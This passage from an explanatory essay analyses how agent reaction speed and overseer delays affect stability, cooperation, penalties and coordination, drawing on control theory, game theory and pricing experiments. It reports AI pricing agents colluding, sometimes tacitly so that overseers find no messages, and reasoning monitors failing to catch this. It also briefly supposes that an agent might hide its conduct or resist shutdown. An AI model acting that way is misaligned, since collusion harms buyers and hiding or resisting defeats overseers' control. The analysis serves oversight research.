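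Another objection is that growth cannot continue for ever, because agents run out of money, computing power or targets, and the linear equations leave out these limits. Faria and Martynyuk analyse what happens just past the critical delay when hostility does not rise in proportion to arms. If its growth slows as arsenals grow, the two sides settle into a repeating cycle of build-up and relaxation. If it accelerates, an accident can set off runaway escalation. They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This goes further than their mathematics, which shows that one equilibrium becomes unstable, not that the countries will fight.

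A natural limit helps less the further away it is. If a fault has reached 100 of a bank's million accounts and the number doubles every ten minutes, the fault will stop spreading after a little over two hours, but only because it will have reached every account.

Overseers can also stop a system completely instead of steering it. The condition a·D < 1 applies to corrections proportional to the error, and a full stop avoids the swings that such corrections can cause. A full stop after a 30-minute delay would end the disturbance at eight times its original size if it reached every agent involved, but people would have to be able to tolerate the damage. A circuit breaker, which halts activity automatically at a preset limit, can stop the system without waiting for a person.

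### Slow supervisors and fast inner loops

Many fast systems run safely with slower human supervision. When the frequency of a power grid drifts, governors at the power stations adjust the turbines within seconds, while control room staff decide over minutes and hours which stations should run. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot uses the stick to signal how the aircraft should move, and computers adjust the control surfaces many times a second. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable to fly without these computers.

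Engineers call this supervisory control. An automatic inner loop handles fast disturbances, and people in a slower outer loop set its targets and limits, so each loop needs to be fast only relative to its own disturbances. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly describes human oversight of AI as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening around the loop in which the AI works. If a disturbance doubles every second and the inner loop responds in ten milliseconds, a·D is 0.007. The human delay then matters only for slower changes, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity.

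Nakahira and colleagues tested this division of labour by having people steer along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel. Fast, inaccurate reflexes dealt with the jolts, and slower, more accurate planning dealt with the bends. When people faced both at once, their error was roughly the sum of their errors on each alone, so reflexes and planning barely interfered with each other. However, the moment-to-moment correlation between that sum and the actual error was only 0.57.

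Supervisory control works only if the inner loop is stable without human help, under every setting the supervisor might choose and every disturbance likely to occur. Otherwise, the supervisor again has to correct a fast disturbance with a long delay.

The inner loop also has to settle well before the supervisor judges the effect of the last change, a condition engineers call separation of timescales. Otherwise the supervisor reacts to a temporary swing, like the bather. A large speed gap is an advantage here because it gives the inner loop time to settle.

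The supervisor also needs to know how close the inner loop is to failing, which may not show in its performance. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, flew small four-rotor drones with increasingly damaged propeller blades. With 10 per cent damage, a self-flying drone followed its course almost as well as an undamaged one because its controller compensated for the damage. At 15 per cent it sometimes went out of control in demanding flights, and near 30 per cent it did so consistently.

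The team found a warning sign in the rotor speeds. A system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. A random reading of this resemblance was higher for a drone with 15 per cent damage than for an undamaged drone 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With 10 per cent damage, it was higher only 59 per cent of the time. The signal does not show how close the failure is, and using it requires a record of normal behaviour for comparison. Overseers of agents could look for similar signs, such as prices or message traffic taking longer to settle after a small shock.

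Finally, the inner loop has to accept new targets from the supervisor. Otherwise, agents from several poles might settle into a steady pattern that their owners could not change, and the poles would be stable without people being in control.

Rival agents may fail the first of these conditions, because their inner loop runs through several owners' systems and no owner can test all of it. In Richardson's equations, each side is stable alone, because without a rival only fatigue acts on it. The instability appears when the two are connected. With three agents, testing every pair can still miss an instability among all three. Control theory offers little help so far. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes AI agents in the language of control engineering, leaves fuller guarantees of stability and the extension to many agents for future work.

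Supervisory control is possible even among rivals. Competing power companies share a stable grid because each must meet the grid operator's technical requirements before connecting its generators. The operator of an online marketplace could likewise test agents together before letting them trade, and exclude those that make disturbances grow. Rival states have no equivalent operator to decide whose agents may connect.

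## How faster reactions change cooperation among agents

In Richardson's equations, each side responds to the other by a fixed rule, and only fatigue slows the arms race. Agents may also hold back because they expect a rival to retaliate. Faster reactions can then support cooperation, because an agent that breaks a deal has little time to profit if its rival responds within seconds. Whether they do depends largely on how clearly the agents can see each other's moves.

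Cooperation of this kind can be good or bad for people. The same mathematics applies whether the agents of two hostile states are keeping the peace by staying out of each other's networks or the agents of two shops are colluding against customers by not undercutting each other's prices.

### Retaliation and the length of a round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one player's payoff.

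| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player earns a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is below 1 because players are impatient and because their dealings may end before the next round. A player who always cooperates gets

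3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting for one round, and the denominator is the payoff from defecting minus the payoff during retaliation.

The discount factor δ depends on the length of a round, Δ, through δ = e^(−rΔ), where r is the rate at which the future loses value. If two trading agents' dealings may end at any moment and last two hours on average, r is 0.5 per hour, and the agents can sustain cooperation if a round lasts less than 83 minutes. If each agent has to wait a day for a manager to authorise retaliation, δ is practically zero and cooperation collapses. If they can respond in a minute, δ is 0.992, and the payoff from defecting could rise from 5 to about 240 before defecting became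 worthwhile.

Speed matters less between rivals who expect to face each other for decades. If r is 10 per cent a year, the condition holds for any round shorter than seven years, so governments did not need fast machines to meet it.

The calculation also assumes that a defector's gains build up over time, so that a shorter round means a smaller gain. But someone who steals a trade secret gets its full value at once. If the payoffs of 3 and 1 are hourly rates and r is again 0.5 per hour, even instant retaliation deters the theft only if the secret is worth less than 4. Responding in a second instead of a minute would add almost no deterrence. And if the defection destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, retaliation can't deter it.

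Meeting the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who each expect the other to defect will keep defecting at any value of δ.

### An experiment with near-continuous play

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction speed affects cooperation among students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, then changed partners. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and they saw each other's choices within a twentieth of a second. In a slower version, the minute consisted of eight equal parts, and players learned each other's choice only at the end of each part. In the one-shot version, they learned it at the end of the minute.

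Mutual cooperation for the whole minute was worth 10 points. The experimenters varied the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation) and the payoff when both defected. The last three columns show the median share of time that both players cooperated, after 12 periods to learn the game.

| Temptation | Both defect | Continuous | Eight parts | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
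| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games, because the players know when the minute ends. Nobody can retaliate after the last moment, so both should defect then. That leaves no reason to cooperate just before it either, and so on back to the start. The students' cooperation did break down, but usually only in the last three seconds or so.

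Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that fast reactions make it cheap to trust the other player for too long. A player who keeps cooperating until the other defects, and then follows, loses at most

(temptation + payoff when both defect − 10) × reaction time

compared with the best possible timing, with the reaction time measured as a share of the period. The students typically answered a defection in 0.6 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the minute. With payoffs of 18 and 4, the most they could lose by waiting was therefore about 0.12 points out of 10. With eight parts, it was 1.5 points. A player who defects much too early can lose far more, since the other will retaliate for the rest of the minute.

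Further sessions divided the minute into between two and 60 parts. With two or four parts, cooperation never got started. It rose steadily as the parts became shorter, and with one-second parts it came close to the continuous level. Most early defections were brief. In 82 per cent of defections before the last ten seconds, the defector went back to cooperating without waiting for the other player to do so first.

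The experiment is good evidence that reaction speed itself can produce cooperation, because the payoffs, the partners and the length of the game were the same at every speed. But the stakes were small, and there were only two players, each with a perfect view of the other. Friedman and Oprea mention a case with higher stakes. In the early 1990s, a computer system let US airlines change their fares rapidly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped the airlines keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

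### When agents see each other only through noise

The opposite can happen when players cannot see each other's moves directly. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes that people tend to treat as one: more patient players, shorter rounds and faster reporting of information. All three have the same effect when players can see each other's moves, but not when their information is imperfect.

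*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows how shorter rounds can destroy a deal. In its model, two firms make the same chemical and agree to limit output to keep the price high. Neither can see how much the other sells, but both see the market price, which falls when total sales rise and also moves at random. They agree that if the price drops below a certain level, both will flood the market for a while. The threat of a price war deters cheating, but a random dip will sometimes start one when nobody has cheated.

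When rounds are shorter, a firm that cheats for one round gains less, so a smaller increase in the risk of a price war is enough to deter it. But each round also gives firms less evidence about whether a rival cheated. Random price movements largely cancel out over a day but hardly at all over a few seconds, so when a round is a hundred times shorter, the average price over that round is ten times as noisy.

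The loss of evidence matters more. Suppose that cheating for a day lowers that day's average price by one standard deviation (the typical size of its random movements), and that deterring it requires raising the chance of a price war by ten percentage points. For shorter rounds, the required increase shrinks in proportion to the length of the round.

| Length of a round | Effect of cheating on the price | Required increase in the chance of a price war | False alarms |
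|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 standard deviation | 10 percentage points | one every 73 days |
| 14 minutes | 0.1 | 0.1 | one every 3.5 days |
| 9 seconds | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.6 a day |

With nine-second rounds, the firms would start a price war every nine hours even if none of them cheated. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that as rounds get even shorter, these false alarms eliminate the entire gain from colluding, and profits fall to the level of ordinary competition.

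The firms can't solve this problem by keeping the fast rounds and judging each other only on the daily average price, because both can see the price during the day. If it has been high all morning, a firm can cheat in the afternoon with little risk of pulling the average below the limit. If it has been low, each firm would like the other to cut output to raise the average. Both foresee this and sell too much from the start.

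A real cartel, the producers of the amino acid lysine, had a similar problem. They first tried to collude by watching the price against a target, but when the price fell, they could not tell who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The sales figures arrived more slowly than prices but showed which company had cheated.

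The result assumes that evidence of cheating builds up gradually. If cheating instead shows up as a sudden event, such as the discovery of a secret contract, players can cooperate until the event occurs and then retaliate. Some cooperation then survives however short the rounds are. Cooperation does not survive if the sudden events are signs of good behaviour, because a few seconds without one is little evidence of cheating.

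Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested a simplified version on students in Tilburg. Pairs chose quantities, saw only a noisy price, and could change their quantities every one, two or three periods. In theory, the payoffs made collusion sustainable only at the middle speed. At every speed, players cooperated about a quarter of the time without communication and about 70 per cent of the time when they could chat for two minutes before each game.

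With chat, players did somewhat better at the middle speed, as the theory predicts, after the researchers corrected for game length. But speed mattered far less than communication. This may be because some players realised they might punish each other for bad luck and agreed in advance to wait. In the chats, 18.5 per cent of pairs at the fastest speed discussed being lenient after a low price, compared with 4.8 per cent at the slowest. In the theory, promises to be lenient shouldn't hold, since a player can break them unseen, but among these students they were associated with longer cooperation.

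### Which case fits AI agents

Agents that can read each other's messages or logs are in a similar position to the students in the continuous game, provided the logs are complete and accurate. Each can see a defection almost at once and respond to it. Shops that post their prices online can do the same. Faster reactions should make cooperation easier for such agents to sustain, and a chance to talk beforehand should help them agree on its terms.

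Rival states often can't tell clearly what the other is doing. Suppose two governments agree that their agents will not probe each other's power grids. Each then sees a stream of failed logins and unexplained faults, some caused by criminals and some with no attacker behind them. If an agent retaliates as soon as these signals look suspicious, it will retaliate by mistake, and it will do so more often if it bases each decision on a shorter period of data. But a confirmed break-in by an identified attacker is a sudden event that can justify a response without many false alarms.

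Speed may therefore work against the public interest by strengthening cooperation among market competitors and weakening restraint in covert conflicts. There are exceptions, since many commercial deals are secret and states can agree to inspections or exchange logs. But sharing logs with an enemy reveals how one's systems work, so the agents that can observe each other best will usually be those whose owners have the least to fear from being observed.

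### Collusion among pricing agents

Most of the evidence on cooperation between AI agents comes from simulated markets. Economists first studied Q-learning programs, which estimate how profitable each price will be in a given situation and update these estimates by trial and error. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that such programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes, however, that the programs often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. Language models can follow written instructions in a market they have never seen, so neither obstacle necessarily applies to them.

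In August 2026 Anthropic described a game in which three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and resold them. The company told each agent to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round, "A price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Three rounds would take less than two minutes at 36 seconds a round, the figure for GPT-6 Astra at its medium setting.

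Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public board where they listed their goods, so an overseer looking for a conspiracy would have had no messages to search.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their overall payoffs. Fast communication is evidently not enough for cooperation. Anthropic attributes the result to the agents' similarity, which made them prone to the same bad decision. It does not report how often either game ended in these ways, so the experiments show that such outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

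Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much collusion depends on the sellers being alike in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and had no information about demand for their products or the theory's predictions for this market. The researchers set each agent's patience by telling it the period over which to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
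|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The first two rows agree with the threshold for δ, since patient agents colluded and short-sighted ones did not. The row on data fits the theory of noisy monitoring. An agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to retaliate, so the rival has less reason to fear retaliation. A difference in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed.

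Collusion had almost vanished with five sellers, which gives some hope that having more AI systems will discourage it. Anthropic's groups had up to eight members and colluded anyway, but they sold identical goods, and some had a private channel. Adding sellers makes it harder to collude without communicating, but probably does less to prevent collusion when the sellers can talk to each other.

Small choices by an agent's owner also affect whether agents cooperate. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. Most conventional learning programs eventually drove prices down to about cost, although those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds. But two language models could keep prices well above cost when they saw the full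 history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. When they saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

The comparison cannot show whether slower agents compete harder, because the second arrangement also hid the rival's prices and had the model choose probabilities for a range of prices instead of a single price. In some markets that mixed the two arrangements, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, yet both still sold above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing a pricing agent takes more than inspecting its model and instructions.

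Instructions that support collusion may look innocent. In the four-seller market of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each agent's instructions are to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and it receives a table of every firm's prices in the last 20 rounds. Any manager might give an agent the same goal and data, but collusion needs patience, which the goal encourages, and a clear view of rivals, which the table provides.

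There is little evidence yet from real markets. Keppo and colleagues note that companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices. They cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, who found that earlier pricing software raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. That fits the laboratory finding that collusion weakens when competing sellers differ, but it doesn't show how language models will behave outside the laboratory.

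### What overseers can look for

Some commercial systems already let an agent prepare a price change and wait for a person to approve it. This slows the agents to the approver's pace, but approvers may have no reason to object. Each request is to match a competitor's price, which shops do every day. The harm comes from the pattern across several companies, and each approver sees only one company. Approvers also work for the seller, which profits from the higher price. Agents can therefore collude against the public even when each one is under full human control.

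Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that monitoring an agent's written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion by itself. They tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers, and measured separately whether a model's reasoning reflected how it arrived at its prices and whether it disclosed the model's intentions. The most collusive model's reasoning disclosed its intention to cooperate but did not accurately reflect how it arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning was most faithful in structure also kept prices above the competitive level.

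Keppo and colleagues would judge agents by their prices, since high prices harm buyers whatever reasoning led to them. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the competitive price and compare the agents' prices with it. A regulator would have to estimate the competitive price from cost and demand data that companies keep private, and buyers would keep overpaying in the meantime.

Prevention looks easier. Explicit instructions not to collude influenced the agents that Keppo and colleagues tested, and limiting one seller's access to market data cut the excess price from 22 to 7 per cent. A competition authority could restrict the exchange of such data. Governments that want their military agents to keep to a truce would instead need to make each side's actions easier for the other to see.

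## What changes when one party reacts more slowly than the others

In most of the experiments on cooperation, the players could respond to each other equally fast, but real rivals often cannot. A shop that changes its prices every hour may compete with one that changes them only on Sundays, and both may answer to an authority that takes months to open a case. Unequal speeds can raise prices without collusion and make penalties less effective, but in some conflicts they favour the slower side.

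### Fast and slow sellers

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers for a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices at any hour, one changed them only in the early morning, and two changed them only on Sundays, just after midnight. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the two fast retailers changed their own prices for that product 13 and 34 per cent more often than usual. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest, and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more.

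Brown and MacKay explain how speed could affect prices with an example. Two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to make. Each seller's sales are

1 − own price + other seller's price

If a seller takes the other's price as fixed, its most profitable price is half of (1 + the other's price), so when both set their prices at the same moment, both charge 1.

Suppose one seller keeps its price for a week and the other can respond at once. If the slow seller cuts its price by 10 cents, the fast one will cut by 5, so the slow seller gains only half the customers it would have gained if its rival's price were fixed. This makes price cuts less attractive, and the slow seller does best to charge 1.50. The fast one then charges 1.25.

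| When the fast seller can respond | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not until the next week | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway through the week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| At once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

Both sellers earn more at their customers' expense, without any agreement or threat. The slow seller also has a reason to stay slow, because both prices would fall back to 1 if it matched its rival's speed. Brown and MacKay calculate that one of two equally fast sellers would give up as much as 8 per cent of its profit to become slower.

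This changes if both sellers use programs that set prices by a formula. Owners usually rewrite these programs less often than the programs change prices, so each seller can count on the other's formula staying the same for a while. Suppose each program charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both prices settle at 1.50, which is what a cartel would charge, and neither seller can gain by changing its formula alone. The formula contains no punishment and ignores past prices, so a regulator who read it would need detailed knowledge of demand to tell it from ordinary competition.

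To estimate the size of the effect, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five retailers' prices and approximate market shares. In the model, average prices were 5.2 per cent higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously. But speed does not explain why the weekly retailers were so much more expensive. Even with simultaneous pricing, in the model, they would charge about a third more than the fastest retailer, because fewer of their customers would shop elsewhere.

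A study of petrol stations by Byrne and colleagues (2025) provides more direct evidence. A legal settlement left one retailer unable to observe and respond to its rivals' prices quickly, and the study found that the resulting difference in speed raised prices.

### When the fast seller dictates the price

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay consider a fast seller whose formula also stays in force for a long time. They use a different demand equation, with a competitive price of 1 and a cartel price of 2. The fast seller's program charges 1.93 as long as the slow seller charges 2.15. If the slow seller charges anything else, the program immediately switches to its most profitable response, which undercuts any price above 1.

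A slow seller that cares only about this week's profit can do no better than charge 2.15. It earns 0.76, barely more than the 0.75 it would earn under ordinary competition. The fast seller earns 1.21, compared with the 1.00 it would earn as half of a cartel.

Speed alone would not produce this outcome. Once the slow seller had set its price at 2.15, the fast one would want to drop to about 1.38 to take more of the customers, and the slow seller would foresee this. The arrangement holds only because the program cannot make that cut. The slow seller does not need to understand what is happening. Brown and MacKay found that prices moved rapidly to the same outcome in simulations where the slow seller just learned from experience.

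MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law cannot solve this problem, because the harm arises even when firms do not collude. They propose regulating when and how firms set prices. In the allergy example, a rule that made every seller post prices at the same hour and banned automatic changes in between would remove the fast seller's advantage.

### Penalties that come late

An overseer is often slower than any of the parties it oversees. Suppose two agents gain g by colluding for one round of length Δ. An overseer catches them with probability p after a delay D and imposes a penalty F. By then they have played D/Δ rounds, so the penalty deters them only if

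p · F > g · D/Δ

With one-second rounds and a 30-minute delay, the expected penalty must outweigh 1,800 rounds of gain from colluding. If the overseer catches one case in four, the penalty itself must exceed 7,200 rounds of gain. It must be even larger if agents who escape detection keep colluding.

The inequality makes speed look worse than it often is, because many gains do not come by the round. Two shops that overcharge their customers earn no more by changing prices every second, since the customers arrive at their own pace. If G is the gain per hour, the gain per round is G·Δ, and the length of a round cancels out:

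p · F > G · D

Collusion that earns $1,000 an hour brings in $500 during an overseer's half-hour delay. If one case in four is detected, a penalty above $2,000 makes collusion unprofitable on average, whether the agents respond to each other every second or every minute. Halving the overseer's delay would halve the necessary penalty.

Gains rise with the number of rounds when the agents take something new in each one, for example by copying another file from a rival's server. If they can reinvest what they take, the slower party's delay matters even more. When the rate of gain doubles every ten minutes, the total after half an hour is 3.4 times what it would have been at the starting rate, and after two hours almost 500 times.

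Faster agents also leave more evidence. Suppose an overseer inspects one round in a thousand at random and always recognises collusion. Within half an hour, the overseer has a 3 per cent chance of catching agents that play one-minute rounds and an 83 per cent chance of catching agents that play one-second rounds. The penalty needed to deter collusion rises from about 1,000 rounds of gain to about 2,200, although the fast agents play 60 times as many rounds. The overseer needs to inspect only about two of the fast agents' rounds per half hour, but recognising collusion in a single round is difficult.

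### What a penalty means for an AI agent

An AI agent has no money of its own, so its owner pays any fine. The fine can change the agent's behaviour if the owner responds by choosing a different agent, supervising it more closely or telling it to count expected fines as a cost. Owners can make these changes before the agent starts work, when its speed does not matter. But they have little reason to do so if they expect to profit even after paying the fine.

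A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. If a company has $1 million and the overseer catches one case in four, the expected fine is at most $250,000, so no fine can deter a scheme that brings in more than that before anyone detects it. Shortening the delay is then more useful than raising the fine.

An overseer could instead threaten to shut the agent down. But an agent that finishes its task in two minutes loses nothing if it is shut down after 30. An agent with longer-term aims might behave well to avoid a shutdown, but it would also have a reason to hide what it was doing or to resist.

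All of this assumes that agents weigh costs against benefits sensibly. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents defected together and ruined their own payoffs, which suggests that a penalty that is large enough in theory may still fail to deter them.

### When slowness is a strength

A party that cannot react quickly also cannot give in quickly. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by limiting their own choices. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

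Overseers can use their slowness in the same way. Suppose a marketplace has a rule that bars any agent that places more than 100 orders a minute. The agent gains 10 if it breaks the limit and the marketplace lets it off, and loses 50 if the marketplace bars it. Barring the agent costs the marketplace 20 in lost fees, while letting it off costs 5. A manager who decides each case on the spot will let the agent off, and an agent that expects this will break the limit. If software applies the rule and nobody can change it before tomorrow, the agent does better by staying within the limit.

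The agent has to know about the limit beforehand and believe that nobody can waive it. The overseers also have to choose the limit well, because they can't correct it during the day either. An agent that tries one new tactic a second can try 86,400 ways to get around the limit before the overseers first revise it.

Being unable to react is an advantage in only some conflicts. In Brown and MacKay's second example, if the fast seller responds as profitably as it can, it earns 0.82, while the slow seller, whose price is fixed, earns 0.76. Commitment helps most when one side's firmness makes it worthwhile for the other to back down, as in the game of Chicken or a dispute over scarce resources.

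### Racing to commit

Fast agents can commit themselves too. An agent could change its own code so that it never accepts less than a certain share, and then show the change to its rivals. Rivals that learn of this in time have to adapt to it. This leads to a commitment race, in which each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have done.

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 hours of computing time and get nothing unless they agree. If one commits to taking at least 60 and the other finds out in time, the second does best to accept 40. If both commit to at least 60 before hearing from each other, neither can back down, so both get nothing. This is more likely when agents are in a hurry, because they commit before thinking about what the other side might consider fair.

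An agent can make such demands pointless by refusing some of them. If it considers 50 hours a fair share, it can accept a demand for 60 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The rival then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 hours, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half. But this sometimes leaves both with nothing, and it works badly if the two sides disagree about what is fair.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggests that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid commitment races. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed method might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

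Rivals could also agree that no commitment takes effect for, say, an hour, and that either side may withdraw its own after seeing the other's. If the waiting period is longer than D, people can review the commitments before they become binding.

Keeping people in charge can either weaken or strengthen an agent's bargaining power. An agent that its owner can overrule is less firmly committed than one that nobody can stop, so its rivals may expect the owner to give way under pressure. But an agent that needs a minister's signature for any concession can truthfully tell a rival that it cannot make one before morning.

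### Why rival overseers struggle to act together

Suppose two governments notice that their agents are escalating against each other. Each would pause its agents if it were sure the other would too, but pausing alone would leave it exposed.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses this kind of problem with a story about two generals on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends back a confirmation but will not attack without knowing that it arrived, and so on. Each message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first arrives, B knows of the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows; and after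 the third, B knows that A knows that B knows.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some number could, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it did not, since otherwise the sender might attack alone. But then the plan would work without the last message, so the number was not the smallest.

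The generals would need common knowledge of the attack to be certain of attacking simultaneously. This means that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge.

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show that near certainty may not be good enough for perfectly logical players. In a version with the two governments, A's computer sends B a message if A detects an escalation. B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to one message in a hundred. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. Each gains 1 if both pause, and a government that pauses alone loses more than 1.

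If A's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message was lost (a probability of 1 per cent) or it arrived and the reply was lost (0.99 × 1 = 0.99 per cent). The probability that B heard nothing is therefore 50.3 per cent. In that case B has no reason to think anything is wrong and will not pause, so A does not pause either. If B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, it likewise concludes that the confirmation was probably lost. That would leave A in the position just described, so B does not pause. The same reasoning applies after 20 or 2,000 messages.

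According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players. Human officials would probably stop reasoning this way after a few steps and act. Halpern and Moses note that generals can also settle for a plan in which, if one attacks, the other very probably will too. Still, each government has to guess how much certainty the other will demand.

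### How many confirmations fit into the time available

The number of messages two overseers can exchange is the time available divided by the time each message takes, including the time to read it, consult and reply. The times below are illustrative.

| Who replies | Time per message | Messages in 30 minutes | Messages in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1 second | 1,800 | 86,400 |
| Duty officers with authority to reply | 1 minute | 30 | 1,440 |
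| Officials who must ask a superior | 10 minutes | 3 | 144 |
| Cabinets that must meet | 2 hours | 0 | 12 |

Two governments can agree to a pause in three messages. One proposes it, the other accepts, and the first confirms that it received the acceptance. If one message in a hundred is lost, all three arrive 97 per cent of the time. With five governments, the same procedure takes 12 messages, because the government proposing the pause must exchange three with each of the other four. All 12 arrive only 89 per cent of the time.

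Having computers exchange the messages would not solve the problem, since they already do so in the electronic mail game, but sending fewer messages can help. Suppose two governments agree in advance that whichever detects an escalation will send one message and pause, and that the other will pause on receiving it, without confirming. If the message has a 99% chance of arriving, and a government gains 1 when both pause but loses 10 when it pauses alone, the sender's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, which is better than doing nothing. The receiver knows that the sender has paused, so it does best to pause too.

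Reliable communication makes this easier still. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. A messenger leaves around noon and is certain to arrive in one or two hours. The first general can start preparing when the messenger leaves, and the second when the messenger arrives. Neither needs a confirmation, and it does not matter that they start at different times. The paper points out that this does not resolve the electronic mail game, in which messages can disappear.

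A difference in timing may matter more for governments with fast agents. If one side pauses ten minutes before the other, the other's agents can complete 600 one-second rounds unopposed. The message could name a time for both sides to pause, which would avoid this if their clocks are synchronised and the message is certain to arrive before then. The agents would keep fighting until that time, so a later time makes the pause safer to coordinate but allows more damage.

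These arrangements also assume that both governments want a joint pause. A government that would prefer only its rival to pause could send the message and let its own agents continue. Further confirmations would not expose the deception, so the rival would need a way to check for itself whether the agents had stopped.

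## Flash crashes in automated markets

Markets have a long and detailed record of fast automatic systems working for competing owners, and the case researchers have studied most closely is the crash of 6 May 2010, which briefly took nearly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares. During the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in its main share-index contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost immediately. The exchange could stop all traders in that contract at once, but two rival governments that want to pause their AI agents have nobody who can stop both sides at the same moment.

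### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so anyone who sells them gains when the index falls.

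The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and add an analysis of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. The company had used a program to sell, with a target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means a market can absorb a large order, so the rule was reasonable as long as volume reflected real demand.

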